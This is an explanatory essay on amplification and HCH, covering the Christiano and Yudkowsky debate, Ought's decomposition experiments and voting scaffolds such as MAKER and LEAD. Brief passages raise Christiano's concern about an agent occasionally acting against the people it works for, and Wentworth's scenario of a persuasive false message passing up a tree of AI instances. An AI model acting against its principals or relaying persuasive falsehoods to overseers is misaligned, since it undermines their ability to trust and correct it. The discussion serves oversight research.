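4. Nobody can write a good textbook on a theory without understanding it.

Step 1 is part of the set-up, and step 2 is plausible, though Christiano only said it might be true. Passing notes along doesn't get around it, since the next copy has just one day to read them. That leaves step 4, which is surely right about a single author but may be wrong about a group. Christiano concluded that the understanding would have to be spread over a large number of copies, which would still have to agree on individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. He said this sounded hard and didn't offer a method.

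Repeating the amplification wouldn't help if no arrangement of copies of H can write the book, because even Ω, the limit of endless rounds, is only an arrangement of copies of H.

The copies could still do part of the job. Someone who doesn't know calculus can follow the rule "multiply by the exponent, then lower the exponent by one" and turn x³ into 3x². With enough such rules, a tree of copies could check a long derivation line by line. Copies could also test the first chapter, since they are the sort of beginners it has to teach. But a test reader for chapter ten needs to have read the first nine, and there isn't time for that. It's also unclear who would decide which derivations belong in the book, or notice that a helpful comparison in chapter two will mislead readers in chapter eight.

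### Inventing a method without the mathematics

In Yudkowsky's version, the agents also last one day. They start out knowing only arithmetic and are clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how a system of them could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks.

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce its error. The simplest method measures how steeply the error rises or falls with each weight, and moves every weight downhill. A program could take better steps if it also knew how each slope changes as each weight changes. The Hessian is the table of all those changes, and for a network with a million weights it has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization uses the information without writing out the table. It picks a direction v, moves the weights θ a tiny distance ε that way, and compares the slopes g before and after:

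change in slopes along v ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε

An agent that knows algebra could do the subtraction and division, but it might not be able to think of the method. Yudkowsky picked this example because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain the method well enough for someone to use it in an engineering design. Acceleration gives people some feel for second derivatives, but not enough to understand the method this well. He admitted the example was slightly dated, because people had stopped using the method.

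The textbook may be harder in one respect, even though it contains no new physics. A program can test a training method by running it and measuring the error, so a group that tried enough variations might find a good one by chance, without knowing why it worked. No such test exists for whether a chapter explains curved space well.

### Shared understanding or blind rule-following?

Yudkowsky thought that if the agents succeeded only by running the code of a general AI, they would resemble the person in the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, who speaks only English and follows written rules for handling pieces of paper. The room as a whole can answer questions in Chinese, although the person inside doesn't understand the language. Christiano had once described a composite to him as people who live for a single day and pass around each other's phone numbers, none of whom has any idea of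 the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and said that Christiano found the name amusing but perhaps not unfair.

But there is a lot of room between one mind that understands everything and a crowd that understands nothing. In Ought's multiplication example, the top instance knows why it can split 351 × 5019 into three products. If a subagent reported that 300 × 5019 was 15,057, the instance could see that the number was far too small. Someone carrying out single steps of a Turing machine would copy the wrong symbol and go on. If every member understands its own piece and how that piece serves the question above it, the group has something better than blind rule-following, even if nobody could explain the whole. The dispute is over whether subjects like general relativity can be cut into pieces of that kind. (Whether the members' good intentions carry over to a whole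 that they don't understand is a separate problem.)

Christiano replied that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far thinking can be decomposed, and that experiments could settle the question. He hoped to find simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed. He didn't plan to test the Hessian-free example, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. But he expected composites to do things that seemed even harder to him. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day each would ever invent the wheel.

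### Do companies already answer the question?

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks companies and government offices have given us the evidence for centuries. He called his critique a deliberately one-sided account of his intuitions and said his considered view was less critical.

Wentworth likens HCH to an infinite bureaucracy in which every official has a few minutes to think and delegates the rest. Defenders of HCH say it would work better than a real bureaucracy because everyone in it is trying to help. Wentworth replies that most real bureaucrats are trying to help too. He thinks bureaucracies work badly mainly because coordination and good interfaces between people's work are scarce.

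He also points to pairs of people who each have half of the knowledge a task needs, such as a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows contract law. Wentworth expects that an owner who also knew the law would end up with a much better contract than the pair. He had seen the same thing at technology companies, where a product designer who could write code did far better than a designer and an engineer together. Nobody has found a general way to close this gap, even though anyone who did could make a lot of money.

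An engineer who agreed with him described teams of ten people designing complicated devices. They could build things that none of them could have built alone, but only by constantly explaining their work to each other, until each knew much of what the others knew. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, which nobody would have seen from the laser's specifications. The engineer expected such a project to collapse if 100 people replaced the ten and each spent a tenth as long on it. If that is right, even successful companies are poor evidence for HCH, because they may succeed through the shared background that HCH removes.

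Wentworth's last worry is that a persuasive message could reach the top of the tree whether or not it's true. Some instance deep in the tree might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive enough, each level passes it on. A very large tree would produce many such messages, and the most persuasive would reach the top, even if every instance meant well.

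Wei Dai, who also doubts that HCH would work, thought Wentworth was relying too heavily on human institutions. In economic theory, most of the inefficiency of organisations comes from people having different interests, and copies of one agent could all want the same thing. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who nearly all wanted the company to succeed but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Prices are useful even among people who trust each other. One commenter's household had spent hours every week negotiating rules about Covid risks. Most of the negotiating ended when the household let people do as they liked and pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection.

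Rohin Shah raised two further differences. The first is that a company has to teach its procedures to every new employee, whereas a composite reuses one model, so setting up an elaborate procedure takes the same effort for ten copies as for ten million. Wentworth accepted this but said that people should then already be testing such procedures. The second is size. If each agent asks two questions, 100 rounds of amplification imitate an organisation of about 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth found this unconvincing, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and one can always hope that things will change at some enormous scale.

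Wentworth's examples do show how much gets lost when people have to explain things to each other, and identical copies have to do this too. But his comparison is stricter than Christiano's. An owner and a lawyer may write a worse contract than an owner who knows the law, but they will probably write a better one than the owner alone, and amplification in Christiano's sense requires only that improvement. It can also work despite a level of waste that would bankrupt a company.

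### Programmers in ten-minute turns

Ben Goldhaber and Ought tested the idea on people between September and November 2018. Volunteers worked in a relay to solve problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both insight and a working program. A typical easy problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a shared code editor, then handed both to someone new. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

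The 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, but the time was spread very unevenly, and only 25 problems had more than five players. If the time had been spread evenly and nothing had been lost in handovers, they should have solved many more. Goldhaber concluded that the relay was probably less efficient than working alone, at least for beginners, but he hadn't made a careful comparison.

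One participant sometimes opened a ten-page document and spent the whole turn reading it. The same participant got furthest when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which takes about ten minutes and requires no knowledge of the larger problem. On the longest chain, 41 players made a good deal of progress, but a mistake in one line of code remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. The final answer to another problem was off by about one part in a hundred million. A participant told Wentworth that relays often ended when someone, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn.

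Shah had expected something like this. Before anyone played, he estimated that a relay would need more than 250 hours and 1,500 people to solve a harder puzzle that he thought would take one person about five hours. That is five times as much work as went into the whole experiment. He was more hopeful about 45-minute problems, partly because he thought the fifth player might ignore the first four and solve the problem alone.

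The relay's players also worked one after another instead of in a tree, and all of them could see the original problem. Ought's other experiments came closer to HCH by having people split a question into subquestions, which others answered without seeing the rest. To keep the pieces small, Ought (2018) gave each workspace a time budget, which a worker could use or pass on with a subquestion, and limited the number of characters going in and out.

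### From solving problems to judging answers

Ought stopped these experiments in March 2019 because splitting up any interesting task took extremely large trees, according to its *What we do and why* (2019). It decided to split up the checking of answers instead. For example, rather than list the nouns in a sentence, people now had to decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to a question about its nouns. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku, and if an expert or a trained model can already produce good answers, a tree doesn't need to produce them again. Judgements about which answer is better can also serve as a reward in training.

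Christiano had suggested studying how people evaluate experts' arguments for a related reason. Evaluating arguments looks easier than solving problems, but he thought the difference was probably superficial, because people who can evaluate arguments will find it much easier to build them together.

In Ought's version, a judge had to say what a music critic thought of an album but could read no more than 650 characters, too few to cover the review. Two experts had read the whole review, and one gave an honest answer while the other gave a plausible wrong one. The judge could ask up to six questions, which both experts answered. A new judge then had to decide, in the same way, which of the two answers to a question was honest. The experts could lie about anything except the review's exact words and where they appeared.

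The trees grew too large here as well. If every judge asked all six questions, a tree with three levels below the first judge would need 259 judges in total. One real tree ran for over two months without reaching an answer, even though 22 people worked on 42 subquestions in 195 separate assignments. Ought then let the experts agree on a single branch to follow and concede the others, so that each extra level added only one judge. It had also hoped that trying to win would lead players to discover good strategies for asking questions. Most of what they came up with suited only this game, and Ought decided its own staff would have to design the strategies.

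The last of these experiments, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), was much smaller and easier to measure. It used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with short quotes. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument. Each step went to at least four judges, who saw only that step and estimated how likely its conclusion was. A program accepted the claim only if every step passed.

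| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotes, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%. The judges did catch some bad arguments. In nine of the 25 trees for false claims, roughly a quarter or more of the judges gave some step less than a 25% chance, compared with one of the 24 trees for true claims.

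But the figures in the table overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the data. Judges disagreed so much about the same step that the choice made a large difference. With a pass mark of 50%, where roughly three-quarters of the judges on each step had to rate it above that mark, the program accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones, so it got only 28 of the 49 right. The same expert also wrote the claim and the argument for it, and was supposed to pick claims that suited a tree of this size.

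Some of the mistakes bear on whether understanding can be divided. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which made them sound like teenagers. The full review made clear that they were older, for example by mentioning that one had finished college, but this evidence was too scattered to fit into a 200-character quote. Other reviews praised a film over a whole paragraph without saying in any one sentence that it was good. An ordinary reader could understand such a paragraph, but the judges saw only fragments.

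Larger trees might handle such cases, as Ought hoped, but it couldn't tell from its data whether even two levels were better than one. The two-level judges also sometimes had more text to read, up to 600 characters instead of 400. Ought (2020) stopped the evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and began building tools for forecasters.

### Predicting what a researcher will conclude

*Part 2 amplifying generalist research via forecasting* reports an experiment, also inspired by Christiano's ideas, that tried to multiply the work of one trusted person. That person was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books. She chose ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution, including one that Britain's legal climate favoured industry more than the rest of Europe's did. Nineteen forecasters then predicted what she would conclude about each claim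 after about 45 minutes of research. She checked eight of the claims, picked at random, in six hours.

The forecasters didn't know which claims she would check, so they had a financial incentive to take all ten seriously. In principle, the same few checks could keep forecasters honest about 100 claims if the prize money grew to match.

Their average prediction scored −0.5, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to something that then happened. Van Nostrand's first guesses, after three minutes per claim, scored about −4, which is like giving such an event a 5% chance. Asking the whole group cost about 20% more than having her research the question and gave around 73% as much information per unit of cost, so in total it gave a little under 90% as much information as her research.

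Most of the gain came from the first two predictions on each claim, perhaps because one of the best forecasters usually went first. A second group, paid workers from an online platform, scored about as badly as Van Nostrand's first guesses, though they put in less effort and had less information about who would judge the claims. Before reaching her conclusions, Van Nostrand read the forecasters' sources with their opinions removed, and this may have moved her towards their answers.

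The group succeeded without decomposing the problem. Every forecaster saw the whole claim and could research it freely, and nobody had to combine pieces they didn't understand. The result shows that a few capable people can sometimes stand in for a trusted one, which would be useful for oversight, but it doesn't show how to write the textbook.

### What can small trees tell us about large ones?

The failures are only weak evidence that very large trees would fail. Ought's unfinished tree had 42 subquestions, about as many as a full tree with three levels below the top in which each person asks three questions. If Shah's estimate for the relay was roughly right, the volunteers would have failed on a hard problem whether or not a larger group could solve it. They also had little practice and no time to work out good procedures. Shah recalled, though not with certainty, that Ought chose especially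 hard cases to find the weak points.

But if no small-scale failure counts against the idea, Wentworth is right that it has become very hard to test. Researchers could instead look for a trend, such as whether accuracy keeps rising as trees get deeper, or whether handing work over takes less effort as people improve their notes. Ought wanted to show that accuracy keeps rising with depth but didn't manage to.

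The successes don't carry over to large trees either. People chose claims and problems that seemed suitable for splitting, and split them only once or twice. They also brought an adult's general knowledge to every piece, so a judge who saw two sentences of a film review already knew what films and reviews were.

None of these experiments tested step 2 of Christiano's argument, because every participant could have understood the whole review or puzzle with another hour or two. The hardest relay problems needed about nine turns' worth of one person's time, whereas three years of learning general relativity would take about a thousand of H's days. Researchers discussing Ought's work suggested a closer test, in which people with limited time who haven't read a textbook try to solve its hardest exercise. One of them didn't expect a small number of people to manage it without help, such as software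 that splits up the questions or reuses strategies that worked before.

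## Do errors grow or cancel as more copies are used?

A single wrong line of code held up the longest chain in the programming relay. Any long chain is fragile in this way if every step has to be right. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. For a million steps, the chance written as a decimal has more than 4,000 zeros before the first nonzero digit. To have even odds on a task that long, the agent would have to average no more than one error in about 1.4 million steps.

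Recursion has the same problem, because a mistake deep in a tree can pass up through every level. If each instance were 99% accurate, the tree of 88,573 instances mentioned earlier would contain nearly 900 mistakes.

Real errors aren't quite independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* gave models the plan and the knowledge for a long task, and found their accuracy on each step still fell as the number of steps grew. Models were more likely to make a mistake when they could see their earlier mistakes, and making the model larger didn't fix this. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law. In practice, runs tend to go either fine or badly wrong.

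A scaffold can stop a model from seeing its old mistakes by giving each step to a fresh copy, which sees only the current state of the work. These copies will make mistakes too, but the scaffold can then give the same step to several of them and compare their replies.

### Voting on every step

One way to compare replies is first-to-ahead-by-k voting. The scaffold keeps asking fresh copies the same question until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose each copy is right with probability p, and all the copies that are wrong give the same wrong answer. Then

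success per step = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

To see why, suppose the margin is 3 and the votes come in as right, wrong, right, right, right. This sequence has probability p⁴(1 − p). If every vote is reversed, the wrong answer wins, and the probability is (1 − p)⁴p. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely as the second. Every sequence that the right answer wins has an opposite, and the ratio is the same for each pair because the winner always finishes exactly three votes ahead. For a margin of k, the same argument gives odds of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1 in favour of the right answer.

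| Accuracy of one copy | Margin k | Success per step | Success on a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 (no real vote) | 99% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 2 | 99.99% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 3 | 99.9999% | 36% |
| 99% | 4 | 99.999999% | 99% |
| 40% | 1 (no real vote) | 40% | practically 0 |
| 40% | 3 | 23% | practically 0 |
| 40% | 4 | 16% | practically 0 |

At 99% accuracy, each extra vote of margin makes errors about 99 times rarer. A margin of 3 takes 3.1 votes per step on average and a margin of 4 takes 4.1, so moving from 3 to 4 uses a third more computation and raises the chance of finishing the whole task from 36% to 99%. A margin of 5 would give about a 90% chance of finishing a billion steps.

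At 40% accuracy, if the wrong copies all agree, the same procedure makes each step less accurate, and a larger margin lowers accuracy further. If the wrong copies give scattered answers, the right answer can win with 40% of the votes or fewer. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tried this on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. According to Cognizant (2025), where most of the team worked, single models had failed after hundreds of steps.

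Their system, MAKER, gives every move to new copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each copy sees the rules, the previous move and the current position, and replies with the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold accepts a reply once it has three more votes than any other. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The run took at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. Before the run, Meyerson and colleagues measured each candidate model's error rate on a sample of steps and used the voting formula to estimate the full cost. They estimated that GPT-4.1 mini would be thousands of dollars cheaper than any other proprietary model. More capable reasoning models would have cost more even if they made no errors.

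MAKER also throws away any reply that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Replies of ordinary length were wrong roughly one time in a thousand, and very long ones about one time in ten. A copy that had misread the position often repeated itself while trying to make sense of it. Throwing these replies away hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which two copies were wrong at once, which matters more for a vote.

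Step 10,241 took 18 votes to settle. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but many copies mistook disk 14, the first on one list, for the top disk and made the same illegal move. Luckily, they wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so the scaffold split their votes between two wrong answers.

MAKER shows that errors can cancel over a very long task, making the composite far more reliable than one copy, but the copies didn't have to work out how to do the task. The researchers gave them a method in the prompt that determines every move: if the last move wasn't of the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The researchers had also divided the task into single moves in advance. They accept that a short program could solve the puzzle, and say they wanted to test how reliably models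 carry out instructions, separately from whether they can think of a plan.

In a smaller experiment, the copies divided the task themselves. Some copies proposed ways to divide a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals. They chose the answers and the way to combine them by the same process. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95% of products of two six-digit numbers. But multiplication is especially easy to divide, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important problems can be divided into such small steps.

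### What if most copies are wrong about the same step?

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) argue that the Towers of Hanoi suits voting unusually well. When they tested OpenAI's o4-mini with up to 12 disks, its error rate was at most 8% on every step. They then tried Checkers Jumping, in which n red pieces and n blue pieces change places along a row with one empty cell. Pieces only move forwards, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over one piece of the other colour into it. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so 13 pieces a side need only 195 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt contained a winning strategy.

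The models were almost always right on most steps, but wrong more than half the time on a few. When they were wrong, they had usually picked a good move but written out the new row with one piece too many or too few in a long run of identical letters. Different copies tended to make the same mistake.

Suppose, for example, that every copy gets the same 194 of the 195 steps right, but on the remaining step 40% of copies are right and 60% give the same wrong answer. The average accuracy is 99.7%. If the errors were spread evenly over the steps, a vote with a margin of 3 would almost certainly solve the puzzle. Because they all fall on one step, a single copy solves the puzzle 40% of the time, and voting lowers that to 23%. Meyerson and colleagues measured a model's average error rate on a sample of steps, which could easily miss such a step.

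LEAD tries to get past hard steps by letting the model look ahead. It works as follows:

1. The scaffold asks several copies for the next move. If they all agree, it accepts the move.
2. If they disagree, it asks other copies to write out the next eight moves. Some start from the current position and some from the position one move earlier.
3. It discards any sequence from the earlier position that doesn't begin with the move already made.
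4. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote for what to do now, and the voting goes on until one answer leads by three.

Looking ahead may reveal that a move leads to an impossible position. Starting earlier can also help, because a step may be hard only when the model has to begin there. With 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

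These are the shares of runs that solved the whole puzzle:

| Model | Pieces a side | One call per step | Voting, margin 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
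| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Ordinary voting raised Qwen's success rate from 0% to 100% with 14 pieces a side, and it also beat LEAD on that puzzle. But success doesn't fall steadily as the puzzle grows. For GPT-5.2, it goes from 20% to 100%, 0%, 96% and 0%. The length of the task can't explain these swings, which seem to depend on whether a given size happens to contain a step that most copies get wrong.

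On the largest puzzles, size 17 for GPT-5.2 and size 16 for Qwen, the copies in LEAD's first round often agreed unanimously on a wrong move, so the scaffold never looked ahead. Pushkin and Abbé increased the first round to 70 votes for these two puzzles. With GPT-5.2, LEAD then used about 44 million tokens per solution, compared with 2 million for ordinary voting, so the two methods didn't use equal compute. Using the extra tokens for more ordinary votes wouldn't have helped on a step where the wrong answer is the most common one, but it might have helped on puzzles that ordinary voting solved some of the time.

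Pooling votes from different starting points mattered most. When Pushkin and Abbé removed it, o4-mini's success rate with 13 pieces a side fell from 76% to 0%, compared with 28% when they removed the looking ahead. They also found that different models got stuck on different steps. A mixture of models might therefore do better than copies of one, though that would no longer amplify a single agent. Numbering the pieces might be simpler still, since the disks in the Towers of Hanoi have numbers and the models rarely lose track of them. Pushkin and Abbé suggest this but haven't tested it.

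### Christiano's reliability amplification

Christiano noted in October 2016 that capability amplification would make an agent less reliable, because a larger composite has more copies that can fail. He proposed alternating it with "reliability amplification", which combines copies that usually behave well into a composite that behaves well more reliably. He was concerned more about an agent that occasionally acts against the people it works for than about arithmetic mistakes.

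In his scheme, three copies discuss what to do and each proposes an action. Each then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the scaffold picks at random among those with the most votes. If only one copy has gone wrong, the other two may outvote it. If failures are independent, two of the three copies fail together far less often than a single copy does.

Whether errors shrink or grow depends on the agent's initial failure rate. Suppose that capability amplification combines ten copies into a composite that fails if any one copy fails, and that reliability amplification then takes the majority vote of three such composites. If the agent fails 0.1% of the time, the composite fails 1% of the time, and the vote brings this down to 0.03%. The agent has become both more capable and more reliable. But if the agent fails 1% of the time, the composite fails 9.6% of the time, and the vote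 only brings this down to 2.6%. In this example, repeated rounds reduce the failure rate toward zero only if it starts below about 0.35%, and increase it if it starts higher.

This is the best case, and Christiano expected a smaller improvement in practice. Many questions have no single right answer for the copies to agree on. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random, three copies will nearly always propose three different answers. Unless the copies can recognise a good proposal, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1%. A series of decisions is harder, because each copy may have its own plan, and choosing one copy's first move commits the others to a plan they don't know. Arguing about proposals also leaves each copy less time to think.

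A commenter noticed that the proposal also assumes the agent's chance of failing is small on every input. If the agent nearly always fails on some inputs, combining copies makes failure even more likely on those inputs. Pushkin and Abbé's hard steps are a clear example.

### Producing a right answer and picking it out

Many tasks don't come with a list of small steps to vote on, so a scaffold has to compare complete answers. If an agent solves a problem 5% of the time, 64 independent attempts include a correct one with probability

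1 − 0.95⁶⁴ = 96%

On average, though, only about three of the 64 answers will be right. A composite that can't tell which three has gained very little.

Even a fairly good verifier may not be enough when right answers are rare. Suppose about 5% of attempts are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 64 attempts, it accepts about three right answers and six wrong ones, so an answer chosen at random from those it accepts is right only about a third of the time. More attempts don't change this proportion. If the verifier accepted only 1% of wrong answers, the chosen answer would be right about 83% of the time.

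The 96% figure is also too high for a set of problems with an average success rate of 5%. If the agent solves half the problems 10% of the time and never solves the other half, coverage can't rise above 50%, however many attempts it makes. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula gives an upper limit whenever problems differ in difficulty. In the data they examined, attempts at the same problem were nearly independent, so most of the shortfall came from these differences.

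Majority voting needs no verifier, but its accuracy has a ceiling. As the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and 40% give the same wrong answer, a vote over very many attempts will almost never be right. Bay and Yearick found that votes settle within a few dozen attempts. Coverage keeps rising after that, and the gap between coverage and voting accuracy consists of problems that the model can solve but the vote gets wrong.

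*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) asked three models 150 questions and collected 16 responses to each. The majority was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one response was right 87.7% of the time, a gap of 9.3 percentage points. A perfect verifier could therefore have corrected 43% of the wrong majority votes. In the other 57%, no response was right, so the composite would have needed to produce a new answer.

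The gap can be much wider on questions of judgement. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) had models predict which position a particular person would take. When Google's Gemini Flash listed several possibilities with probabilities, the list included the true position 73.2% of the time, but the model picked it in only 34.8% of those cases. Picking at random from the lists, which had about four entries, would have done nearly as well. Another method looked for agreement among answers that were more similar to each other. Those answers included the true position only 33.8% of the time, but when they did, the method picked it 81% of the time. Overall, both methods were right about a quarter of the time.

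### Who can tell which answer is right?

An outside check works best. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) used one on the coloured-grid puzzles described earlier. Each puzzle includes a few solved examples, so a program meant to capture the rule can be tested on them. Several copies of DeepSeek V3.2, a frozen model with its extended reasoning turned off, looked for patterns, and other copies turned their notes into candidate programs. The scaffold ran the programs on the examples and submitted the two best answers.

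The method solved 57.5% of 400 puzzles for about 25 cents each, while the model answering once solved 15.5%. Choosing programs by their score on the examples solved about 95% as many puzzles as a perfect choice among the same programs would have, so most failures occurred because none of the programs was correct. Moghe and Chin therefore let the composite look for new patterns when its programs failed, which raised the success rate to 67.3%, at 62 cents a puzzle. They didn't test plain repeated attempts at the same cost, so it's unclear how much dividing the work contributed.

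Few tasks come with solved examples, and the alternative is to have a model check the answers. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how much the results depend on the choice of checker. Small models answered each question four times. When the answers differed, the checker saw one solution for each distinct answer, without the vote counts. It listed the facts and conditions each solution relied on and judged whether they held. The scaffold then chose among the answers the checker had found sound, or kept the majority answer if there were none. The figures below are changes in accuracy relative to a majority vote, in percentage points, on school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and an Indian engineering entrance exam (JEEBench).

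| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice among the four | +6 | +12 | +18 |
| Stronger model, checking in its own way | +5.6 | +9.6 | +12.7 |
| Stronger model, following the checklist | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| Same model, picking its most consistent answer | +0.9 | +0.4 | −1.9 |
| Same model, following the checklist | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |

The same checklist helped when a stronger model filled it in but hurt when the solver used it to check its own work. Models rated their own solutions as sound about ten times as often as the stronger checker did, so their approval was weak evidence that an answer was right.

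Agrawal and colleagues give a rule for when a checker should overrule a vote. Suppose an answer with three of four votes is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1 in its favour) and an answer with one vote is right 20% of the time (4 to 1 against). The checker's approval of the minority answer should then change the result only if the checker is more than 16 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. A checker that approves nearly everything is far below this threshold.

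The gains from the stronger model aren't amplification of the weaker one, for the same reason that gains from a stronger model's hints weren't. The stronger checker may have been able to solve the problems itself. Half of the problems were altered versions of existing ones, and Agrawal and colleagues kept only the altered versions that the checker answered correctly. On the unaltered problems, the checklist produced gains of 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points. In oversight, by contrast, a weaker agent has to judge the work of a stronger one.

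### Can a model correct its own work?

An agent can also try to improve one answer instead of choosing among several. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside information, such as test results. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses three calls. The model answers a question in the first and criticises its answer in the second. In the third, it uses the criticism to write a new answer, or keeps to its original reasoning if the criticism found no errors.

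Every revision risks spoiling a good answer. If a is the model's accuracy before revision, r the share of wrong answers it repairs and b the share of right answers it breaks, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ab

A model that starts at 80% accuracy, repairs 20% of its wrong answers and breaks 5% of its right ones gains four points and loses four, so its accuracy doesn't change. If it started at 95%, it would gain one point and lose nearly five. Better models may also be worse at repairing their errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises a study by Li which found that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones, because the stronger models' remaining errors are deeper.

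*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compares revising old answers with generating new ones at equal compute. The method prompts a frozen model to fix any errors in its solution and otherwise copy it unchanged. Once the model returns a solution word for word, the scaffold stops revising it and starts a new one. A vote among the solutions decides the final answer. About half of first revisions changed nothing, and answers rarely changed after the fourth revision.

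With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the method matched a plain majority vote on three of five sets of math problems and scored up to 7.3 points lower on the other two. It took less time than the vote for the same amount of computation, because a computer can check copied text in parallel. But on logic and spatial puzzles from LiveBench, a broader benchmark, majority voting scored higher with all five models tested, by up to 20.4 points.

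These differences depended largely on how many answers revision repaired and how many it broke. Majority voting was 8.7 points better on average where revision broke more answers than it repaired, while revision was 1.3 points better where it clearly repaired more. Revision also gained 7 to 14.5 points in two tests of Gemma 4, but mainly by correcting the format of the model's answers.

Accuracy was much worse when the model revised more freely. Bilal and colleagues had Qwen keep writing new versions with some randomness and never stopped it early. Its accuracy on 500 competition problems fell from 79.3% to 59.0% as the budget grew. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small models, which corrected themselves less accurately when they reasoned for longer, though that may partly be because harder questions lead to longer reasoning.

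These results are about rereading an argument, where a mistake that seemed right the first time may well seem right again. Some tasks allow a check that doesn't repeat the same reasoning. For example, a model that proposes 71 and 73 as the factors of 5,183 can multiply them to check, without a stronger model or an answer key.

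## How much do subagents add to present language models?

EleutherAI, an open research group, ran an early test of decomposition on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which was bad at arithmetic. The test used nested sums such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1. GPT-3 got 15.4% of the least nested sums right when it had to answer immediately, and 66.4% when it could write out one step at a time, following worked examples. EleutherAI also padded the immediate-answer prompts with spaces to give the model about as much computation as in the step-by-step version. Accuracy was still only 13.9%, so GPT-3 needed the intermediate results, not just extra computation. In another test, separate calls to GPT-3 broke up functions defined in terms of other functions and combined the results. This raised accuracy from 2.8% to 22.0% on the simplest functions, but only from 0% to 0.9% on functions nested three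 deep.

Current models write out their steps without such examples, so subagents now have to improve on a model that already reasons step by step.

### How does a recursive language model work?

Long inputs look promising, because a model's answers tend to get worse as its input grows, even if the whole input fits into its context. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, describe a scaffold that keeps most of the input out of the leader's context. It works as follows:

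1. The scaffold stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python programming session.
2. It tells the leader how long the prompt is, how it begins and how to look at parts of it.
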